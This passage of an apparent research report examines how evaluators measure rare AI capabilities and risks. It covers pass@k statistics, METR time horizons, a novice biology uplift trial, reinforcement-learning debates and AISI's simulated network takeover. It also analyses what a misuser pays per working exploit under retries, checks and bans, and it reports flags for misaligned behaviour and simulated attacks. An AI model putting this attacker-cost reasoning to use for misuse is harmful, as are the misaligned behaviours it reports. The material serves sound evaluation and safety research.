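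Burden and colleagues turned this reasoning into a statistical model and applied it to 68 agents from a competition that had each attempted 69 tasks. They used the size, distance and position of the rewards to estimate each agent's eyesight, navigation, any bias towards left or right, and unexplained noise. Agents with similar overall scores could have quite different profiles. These profiles help predict what an agent will do on a new task, while an overall success rate is a poor predictor.

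Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measure propensities by grading each task by the range of tendencies that allows success. Suppose a model has to choose the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice if the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong preference does if it holds $200. The pattern of mistakes over many such tasks shows how strongly the model prefers one color. Because the tasks are easy, lack of ability is unlikely to explain the mistakes.

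Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on six families of language models, using prompts to push their propensities in either direction. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on others, and capabilities and propensities together predicted better than either did alone.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach from 4 propensities to 28, including risk aversion, need for power and Machiavellianism. A language model wrote the 8,376 test items, each with a target range, and a second model judged each item's range without seeing the target. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This check tests the quality of the items and, according to Romero and colleagues, does not estimate any AI system's propensity.

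The approach is more promising for explaining common behaviour than for predicting rare behaviour. Most of the data come from tasks where a model succeeds or fails fairly often, so an estimate for behaviour that occurs once in a million runs depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

### How the choice of success rate changes the result

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, grades tasks by how long they take people. It fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures, and reports the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate. On its older task suite, METR estimated this length for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success, almost 11 times the 27 minutes it estimated for 80%.

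The choice of success rate also affects how much progress appears. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, gives METR's time horizons for the earlier GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The later model's 50% horizon is more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon is only two minutes longer.

For a rare capability, the relevant success rate may be much lower than 50%. The task lengths at 80% and 50% success determine a logistic curve, which gives the length at which success would fall to 10%. On this curve, the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, from ln 4 at 80% to zero at 50% and −ln 9 at 10%. For Opus 4.5, the task length at 50% is 10.7 times the length at 80%, so the length at 10% would be 10.7^(ln 9 / ln 4), or about 43, times the length at 50%.

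| Success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 10% (extrapolated) | about 34 hours | about 206 hours |

The bottom row is an extrapolation. The older suite has almost no tasks that would take a person 200 hours, so it offers almost no evidence of how often either model would succeed at them. The extrapolation is also very sensitive to its inputs. If the 80% figure for Opus 4.5 were 40 minutes instead of 27, the 10% figure would fall from 206 hours to about 111. At 1%, the original curve would reach about 12,500 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work, which is not a credible finding about the model.

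METR has since updated its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. The update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but someone still has to choose a success rate.

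The right success rate to require depends on the consequences of failure. A company that gives work to an agent has to find and fix its mistakes, so even 80% may be too low, but a thief who can recognise a working exploit loses little by failing nine times out of ten. Success rates in tests can also differ from those in real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon in real use at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

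### Malicious users and the distribution of inputs

The main objection to relying on frequency is that it is an average over some distribution of inputs, and malicious users don't draw their inputs from that distribution. If D(x) is the share of uses with input x, and p(x) is the chance that x leads to a dangerous result, the rate in use is the sum of D(x) × p(x) over all inputs. An attacker looks for an input with a high p(x). Suppose one conversation in 10 million comes from an attacker whose prompt works 90% of the time, and all the others are harmless. Even though this attacker usually succeeds, the overall rate is only 9 in 100 million.

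The expected-harm formula can handle this case because it includes the attacker's successes with all other uses. But nobody knows D(x) before release. Past traffic comes from users of a weaker model, and a stronger one may attract attackers who had no use for its predecessor. Williams and colleagues accept that recent traffic may not match the use of a more capable model, and describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. Their main data also exclude temporary chats, API use, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People planning an attack have good reason to choose one of these options.

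Even for unrequested actions, the choice of inputs can change which model looks worse. In AISI's simulations, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. But OpenAI reports in its system card for Astra that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different tasks and counted different behaviour, but nobody can rank the two models by how often they misbehave without specifying the setting.

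A supporter of the frequency view can reply that evaluators should specify a separate distribution for each threat. For unrequested actions, they could use ordinary tasks with the normal safeguards switched on. For deliberate misuse, they could ask skilled testers to act like a particular kind of attacker. They could then measure the share of sessions in which the attacker succeeds, rather than the share of answers that are dangerous, so that a session would count as a success even if it took 50 attempts.

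This reply answers the charge that the view ignores attackers, but it works better for unrequested actions, where past traffic is a reasonable guide, than for misuse, where evaluators have to guess what attackers will do. Once somebody publishes a prompt that works, other attackers can copy it, and the rate in use can rise sharply even though the model hasn't changed. To specify a distribution for misuse, evaluators would have to assume how skilled the attackers are, what tools they have and how long they keep trying, and the resulting rate could depend on those assumptions as much as on the model.

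## The view that it depends on who can bring the capability out

Any estimate of misuse needs assumptions about the attackers, and some evaluators treat those assumptions as central. They consider a rarely displayed capability a hazard if some realistic actor could bring it out with its own resources. Whether a 1% success rate is high or low then depends on who is making the attempts.

This view answers some questions that are awkward for the others. UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks tokens at random, is harmless because nobody could make the 10^250 attempts required, so a separate rule about reliability is unnecessary. A week of further training counts as a relevant condition if someone who wants the capability can get the weights and pay for the week. One competent attacker among 10 million users matters even if that attacker barely changes the average.

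On this view, whether there is a hazard depends only on whether some actor can bring the capability out. How many such actors there are, and how likely they are to try, are still questions about risk. The view therefore keeps hazard and risk separate, though it may seem to confuse them because the ISO/IEC guide treats exposure as part of risk.

### From assumed misuse to particular actors

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) give an early version of this view in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses them or that the model uses them harmfully on its own. The rule doesn't describe the person misusing the model. But they also point out that users can sometimes supply a capability the model lacks, or get it from other people or AI systems, so what the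 model has to contribute depends on what its user already has.

In August 2026, Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, described the user's role more fully in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Musheno asks how much closer a capability moves a particular actor to a specified harm, and pictures that distance as a ladder to a gate. The gate is the point at which the harm, such as the release of a lethal pathogen, becomes feasible for that actor. The gate's height represents how difficult the harm is to bring about, not how severe it would be. These gates are different from the gating thresholds that developers and regulators set. The rungs are the actor's money, skill, equipment, materials and contacts. Every actor starts with some rungs, and a model may add others.

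An explanation of uranium enrichment hardly helps a novice, who has no centrifuges, but a state with a civilian nuclear programme might gain much more from it. CSIS therefore recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without the model. Evaluators would specify the harm, the actor and the bottleneck that the model removes, then measure any change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise.

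Musheno doesn't discuss a model that supplies a missing step only once in a hundred attempts. Whether such a model helps depends mainly on how expensive each attempt is, whether the actor can tell a success from a failure, and how serious the consequences of a failure are.

### What a rare success costs

Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 1% of attempts, each attempt costs $2, and the user has a program that runs every exploit against a copy of the target and reports whether it worked. If the attempts are independent, the user needs 100 of them on average, which cost $200. About half of such users would have a working exploit within 69 attempts, for $138 or less. About one in 20 would still have none after spending $598 on 299 attempts, though even that is a small sum for most people who want a working exploit.

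More generally, if an attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and each failure costs a further f, the average cost of a success is

(c + v + (1 − p)f) / p.

The user pays for 1/p attempts and checks on average, and all but one of those attempts fail. If each check takes $50 of an expert's time, the average cost in the example rises from $200 to $5,200. If checking is free but each failure ruins $1,000 of materials, the average cost is $99,200.

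The formula also gives the lowest success rate at which an actor can afford enough attempts to expect one success. If checks are free and failures are harmless, someone with $10,000 can on average afford a success at a rate of 1 in 5,000, and a group with $1 million can afford one at 1 in 500,000. Supporters of the view therefore resist setting a single success rate below which a capability stops mattering.

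Each new exploit from model B costs $200, because no prompt works better than any other. With model A, the user pays about $200 to find a good prompt, but if that prompt also works for other software flaws, each later exploit costs only $2. Fine-tuning can similarly cost a lot at the start and make later successes cheap.

### Checking results and surviving failures

The $200 figure depends on the automatic check. Without one, a user who bought 100 answers for $200 would get one good answer on average, but would have no way to identify it. Choosing an answer at random would give a 1% chance of success, the same as buying a single answer.

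Most checks are imperfect rather than absent. Suppose a check accepts every good answer but also lets through a share x of the bad ones, and the user keeps drawing answers until one passes and then acts on it. The chance that this answer is good is

p / (p + (1 − p)x).

The same formula applies to a user with a perfect check whose failures can end the project. A failed break-in may alert the target, or an AI company may close the account of someone whose requests look suspicious. If a share x of failures ends the project, and the user has the money to carry on otherwise, the formula gives the chance of ever succeeding. At p = 1%, the results are:

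| Share of failures that pass the check or end the project | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All | 1% |

The last row covers both a user with no check and a user whose first failure ends the project. The table also suggests how a company can reduce the risk from a rare capability without changing the model. If the company catches one failed attempt in ten and permanently bans the user, a patient attacker's chance of success falls from near certainty to 9%. The chance falls much less for an attacker who can open another account.

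Users who can't check a model's results may know someone who can. For example, a criminal could test the exploits a model writes and sell the working ones to people who couldn't have told which ones worked. The buyers wouldn't need to know that the model fails 99% of the time.

### Software and laboratory work

Software tasks often take little effort to attempt and to check. CSIS gives two reasons why cyber threats have advanced faster than others: models can work directly with code, terminals and networks, and AI development favours skills that are easy to validate. An agent with a terminal can run its own exploit, read the error message and try again, so even a user who knows little about exploits may end up with a good one. Failures matter more when the attacker moves from a private copy to the real target.

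METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Anyone can time a script, so bad suggestions are easy to spot and drop. Participants who used Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour performance of those who used Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

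In a laboratory, checking often means running the experiment, which can take days and use up materials. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the lab.

A low success rate hinders a well-equipped team much less than it hinders a novice. CSIS describes researchers who used language models trained on genomes to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 of these and recovered 16 viable phages, a success rate of about 5%. This took expert staff, specially fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive screening. A novice with the same genomes would have had no practical way to find the 16 that worked.

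Experts may also get more out of a model before an experiment starts. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 points at which a real laboratory had to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria drawn from the laboratory's actual decision. The agents rarely chose the right next experiment, but one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to do so. If that holds more widely, a scientist who can supply the hint will get more out of the same model than a novice will. The paper is a company's preprint, based on one run per task.

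### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of what novices can do in a laboratory, a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

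The primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that the models made people worse at the tasks. It is also weak evidence that the models didn't help, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

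Hong and colleagues later pooled the five tasks in an unplanned Bayesian analysis. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a lower success rate, but a threefold improvement looks unlikely. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier.

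The models had looked much stronger in written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. CSIS cites another study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But writing a protocol doesn't test whether someone can carry it out.

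Part of the explanation may be that novices could not check what the models told them. Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Unlimited attempts do little for someone who repeats a mistake without recognising it, and every failure used up some of the eight weeks.

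Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found from participants' notebooks that many people with language models used the wrong fragments in the DNA-assembly task. Participants had to choose matching fragments from a bank of 17, which only required reading the sequences. In the language-model group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several fragments, and 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong assembly method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%), compared with 20% of all 60. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the bench even with the right fragments.

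All the models in the trial dated from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and that the older ones performed much worse with poor prompts. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by late November 2026, so nobody knows how much better novices would do now. The trial also didn't test experts, who could judge the advice.

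### When the actors change

A judgement about who can obtain a capability can go out of date even if the model stays the same. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, language-model agents can increasingly do some design work on their own, so a wider range of people could use specialised biological models. Automation may also reduce the need for practical skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. People still had to prepare reagents and deal with some equipment failures, and Turner says the work does not establish that novices could do anything dangerous. But a similar laboratory that needed less human help could run the experiments a novice needs to check a model's answers.

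Evaluators may also misjudge existing actors. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience for security, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the participants who had only the internet grew cells, many more than Hong and colleagues had expected.

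Forecasters erred in the other direction on the core tasks. In a companion survey to the trial, experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted that 27% of the group with language models and 12% of the other group would complete them. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. The trial that revealed the error lasted eight weeks, and its results came out almost six months after it ended. Even in a trial like this, researchers observe volunteers who are given a laboratory and materials, rather than attackers. Testers can play the attacker instead, but then the result depends on their own skill. Company thresholds that refer to a particular kind of actor have the same problem.

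Estimating the chance of harm from an actor's abilities is harder still. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from language models. This estimate may be sensible, but nobody can check it soon.

Supporters can reply that the judgement doesn't have to last if the developer can revise it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can reassess it when prices fall or new tools appear, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary. Shevlane and colleagues call for such continuous review after release. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists the reversibility of a deployment as a factor in when assessments are needed. The developer may not need to run another trial,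 since a change in the price of an attempt or the arrival of an automatic check may be enough to change the answer. But the developer has to notice the change before attackers exploit it, and anyone who already has an exploit keeps it after the model is withdrawn.

The reply doesn't work for published weights, because the developer cannot recall them or cut off anyone who has a copy. Those people can later run the model on cheaper hardware and combine it with better tools. If the price of an attempt fell from $2 to 2 cents, a model with a 1% success rate would cost an average of $2 per success instead of $200. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore has to consider every actor who might plausibly use them over the following years, including people who couldn't afford to today. In that case the view comes close to the dispositional one, because somebody may eventually be able to create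 almost any condition under which the model would succeed.

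## Whether one success in many attempts shows a capability or luck

One success in 1,000 attempts doesn't always show that a model has a capability, because the success may have been a lucky guess. How strong the evidence is depends mainly on how often a model without the capability would succeed.

### Estimating pass@k

The formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, requires the true success rate p, which testers don't know. They could make k attempts and see whether any of them succeeds, but the result would be a yes or a no that might change if they tried again. Testers therefore usually make a larger number of attempts, n, count the successes, c, and calculate

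1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success.

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, and the tester wants to estimate pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, uses the observed success rate of 20% and gives 49%. If the attempts are independent, the first method is unbiased, while the simpler formula gives estimates that are too low on average.

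The pass@k estimator is easy to misread when successes are rare. With one success in 1,000 attempts, it reduces to k/1,000, so it gives 10% for pass@100 and 100% for pass@1,000. The 100% means only that one of those 1,000 attempts succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, another 1,000 attempts would have only a 2.5% chance of producing a success.

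### Allowing for lucky guesses

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so its chance of at least one right answer in k guesses is 1 − 0.75^k. That is 76% for 5 guesses, 94% for 10 and 99.7% for 20. Given 20 attempts per question, it could therefore answer almost every question on such a test correctly at least once without knowing anything about the subject.

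The number of successes is more informative than whether there were any. In 100 random guesses at four-option questions, about 25 will be right. A guesser gets at least 30 right about 15% of the time, but at least 40 right less than 0.1% of the time. The tester should spread the attempts over many questions, because a model that always picks option B would be right every time on a single question whose answer is B.

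Random guessing can produce successes even on tests that aren't multiple choice. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which researchers often use to test language models, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. One random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but 1,024 guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. On a test of 30 problems, 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer for about 19 of them.

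UNIFORM, which picks tokens at random, would almost never produce a long proof or a working program, so a single program that passes thorough tests is good evidence that the model has some relevant ability. A wrong program may still pass weak tests.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities

Much of the evidence about rare successes comes from research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to train models to reason. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Trained models get more answers right on the first attempt, but researchers disagree about whether they can solve problems that the original, or base, model could not.

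Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. For example, these are the results for a model called Qwen2.5-7B on 821 mathematics problems that it did not see in training:

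| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the chance of a right answer on the first attempt, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes existing abilities more reliable and doesn't create new ones.

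On the AIME problems, the base model solved 23 out of 30 and the trained model 19, all of which the base model had also solved. But random guessing with 1,024 attempts per problem would also solve about 19 on average, so correct final answers alone are weak evidence of capability. In one of several checks for lucky answers, Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess, mostly ones that the base model sometimes got right without writing out any reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 showed a similar pattern.

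They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which the model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. They found the same pattern in programming, where a solution had to pass a set of tests.

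These checks make luck an unlikely explanation for most of the rare successes, although the AIME sample is tiny. Yue and colleagues also showed that their method can detect a real gain, since a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did better than its base model at every value of k. But their models were small, and they leave open whether a model given much longer reinforcement learning would eventually overtake its base model.

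Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, reached a different conclusion for agents that use tools. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, and varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. On one category of 100 questions, the model had to find one fact before it could look up another, such as a film's director and then the director's nationality. With up to five searches, the results were:

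| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 33.5% |
| 4 | 53.5% | 54.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| 64 | 77% | 81% |

This result reverses the earlier pattern, since the trained model started behind and finished ahead. Zhai and colleagues take it as evidence that training gave the agent new capabilities. But the four-point lead at 64 attempts comes from five questions that only the trained model solved and one that only the base model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Even if the lead is real, 64 failures on a question only rule out a success rate above about 4.6%, so the base model may still be able to answer those five questions occasionally.

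Much like Yue and colleagues, they think training shifted probability towards strategies that the base model already used and added few new ones. The study gives stronger evidence for a difference between training methods. A third model, trained to imitate worked examples of the same 200 training questions, solved only 73 of the 100 test questions. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model missed, while the reverse happened only once.

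In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why ordinary reinforcement learning may struggle to add capabilities. In the common version they study, the training program compares each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. They therefore used 256 attempts per problem to find the problems that a model seldom or never solved. In each of three rounds, they added 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model before continuing with reinforcement learning.

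Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved, counting each model separately, and the new method solved 226 of them. This large improvement doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can add capabilities, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing ideas.

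Some of the 226 gains may also be luck. As Cai and colleagues point out, 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem would fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time, and would have a 40% chance of solving it at least once in another 256. Judging by the counts, the new models also failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved. Chance probably accounts for some changes in both directions, but its effects would have to be very one-sided to produce 226 gains and 38 losses.

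Part of the dispute is over the word "can". Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Taken literally, that includes nearly every problem with a written answer, unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. In practice, all three groups compare models at a fixed budget, where "cannot" means the success rate is too low to show up. A training method that raises a rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would therefore appear to add a capability, even though it changed only a probability. The difference between those rates matters a great deal for safety, whether or not it counts as a new capability.

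### Better results from the same model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved single-attempt success without any training and without checking whether answers were right. Their method raises the probability of each whole answer (the product of its tokens' probabilities) to the fourth power, which strongly favours the more probable answers. Doing this for every possible answer is infeasible, so their program approximates it. As the answer grows, the program repeatedly picks a random point in the text, rewrites everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the two versions to decide whether to keep the new one.

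The table gives the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved on a single attempt. The last row is for the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Lower temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% |

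Just lowering the temperature gave about two-thirds of the improvement that training gave in mathematics. Karan and Du's method came closer to matching training, but generated almost nine times as many tokens. Because neither method changed the weights, the base model must already have had much of the ability that training seemed to add.

Raising the probabilities of a model's answers to a power and rescaling them works only when correct answers are among the more probable ones. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 10% of the time and 18 different wrong answers 5% of the time each. Using the fourth power lifts the correct answer to 47%. But if one wrong answer had a probability of 40% and ten others had 5% each, the fourth power would reduce the correct answer from 10% to 0.4%. A low success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a better sampling method would help.

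### Whether rare success becomes routine

Reinforcement learning can turn occasional success into frequent success because even a few successes give it something to reinforce. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples attempts in groups of eight, about one group in 13 will contain a success. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 1,250 will. A developer who can check attempts automatically therefore has a much better starting point if the model succeeds 1% of the time than if it hardly ever succeeds.

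But training can also make a rare success disappear. Yue and colleagues found that training increased the number of problems a model never solved, even as its average score rose. Training on one kind of problem may also barely improve a model's performance on another, or make it worse. In Karan and Du's experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut Phi-3.5-mini's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

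On long tasks, success can also go from rare to routine quickly because small improvements in each step compound. Suppose a task has 32 steps, an agent has the same chance of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attempt. An agent that completes each step 87% of the time will finish about 1% of attempts. At 96.3% per step it will finish 30%, and at 98.4% it will finish 60%. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

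### A simulated network attack

AISI has a test of about this length, a simulation called The Last Ones in which an agent has to take over a corporate network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

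An agent could hardly complete 32 steps by luck, so even one finished attempt shows that Mythos Preview could carry out the whole attack under the test conditions. Those conditions were favourable, since the network had no active defenders and setting off alerts carried no penalty. But each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit, so a higher limit might have produced more finished attempts.

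Its success rate is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts runs from about 7% to 65%. Opus 4.6 finished none of its 10 attempts, which only rules out a success rate above about 26%.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that Mythos Preview had failed to complete in April, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

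The doubling from 3 to 6 successes in 10 attempts is weak evidence that a rare success became routine in a month. The interval for 6 out of 10 runs from about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for 3 out of 10. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, two sets of 10 attempts with nine successes in total would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time.

The two results also come from different versions of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an early internal version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one from April, and attributes some of the disagreement about how good the model was to confusion between the two. If the rise from 3 to 6 is real, changes to the model may explain it. Two results are too few to show how fast success rates usually rise or whether they would keep rising.

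AISI's shorter hacking challenges give better evidence that success can become common within about a year. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. But this improvement came over several generations of models, and it doesn't show that every rare success will become common.

### What the results mean for the three views

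On the dispositional view, a success that isn't luck is some evidence of a capability, but the model also has to be reliable under some set of conditions. Karan and Du's results show that this reliability can depend on the sampling method, so a tester who sees a low success rate at an ordinary temperature should try other methods before concluding that the model lacks the ability. Mythos Preview is hard to judge because Harding and Sharadin give no minimum level of reliability. A true success rate of 65% would probably satisfy most people, but 7% might not.

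For evaluators who care how often a model succeeds in use, pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, is usually the relevant figure when nobody selects among the outputs. By that measure, Zhai and colleagues' trained agent was slightly worse than its base model, and its lead at 64 attempts would matter only in uses that allow about that many. These evaluators also have to remeasure pass@1 whenever the model or the sampling method changes. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, 150 steps of training raised it from 10% to 25%.

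If the answer depends on who can bring the capability out, the relevant k is the number of attempts that an actor can make and check. An actor who has the model's weights can also use the check as the reward for further training. Zhai and colleagues trained their small agent in about 55 hours on one graphics processor, although training a larger model to do something harder would take far more computing. If the model almost never succeeds, training would have little to reinforce, and the actor would probably need worked solutions from an expert or a stronger model first.

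## How rare behaviour is estimated before it is seen

Counting successes becomes impractical when a behaviour is very rare. To rule out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, a tester needs almost 3 million attempts in which the behaviour never appears. A simulated deployment of a million conversations would probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million. Researchers instead estimate the rate by extrapolating from the worst results in a small test, sampling from an altered model that shows the behaviour more often, or splitting a rare event into a series of more common ones.

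An estimated probability for one query covers only the random variation in a model's answers to that prompt, while an estimate for a population of queries also covers variation in which prompts people send. An estimate for an agent has to cover the whole run, because the event may depend on hundreds of actions and on what happens after each one.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for populations of queries. It measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one random answer to that query shows a specified behaviour. A test normally records only whether each answer was harmful, so two queries that both get a refusal can look the same, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion.

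From these probabilities they forecast three measures of risk for a larger set of n queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities.

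Models A and B from earlier in the report show how these measures can differ. A always succeeds on 1% of prompts, and B succeeds 1% of the time on every prompt. For 100 random prompts, the aggregate risk averages 63% for both. But with a threshold of 50%, the behaviour frequency is 1% for A and zero for B. The worst-query risk is always 1% for B, but it is 100% for A if the 100 prompts include one on which A succeeds. The worst-query risk matters most to an attacker who can reuse a prompt, while the aggregate risk matters to a company that answers each query once.

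The queries with the highest elicitation probabilities often account for much of the risk, so the forecast depends on how those probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

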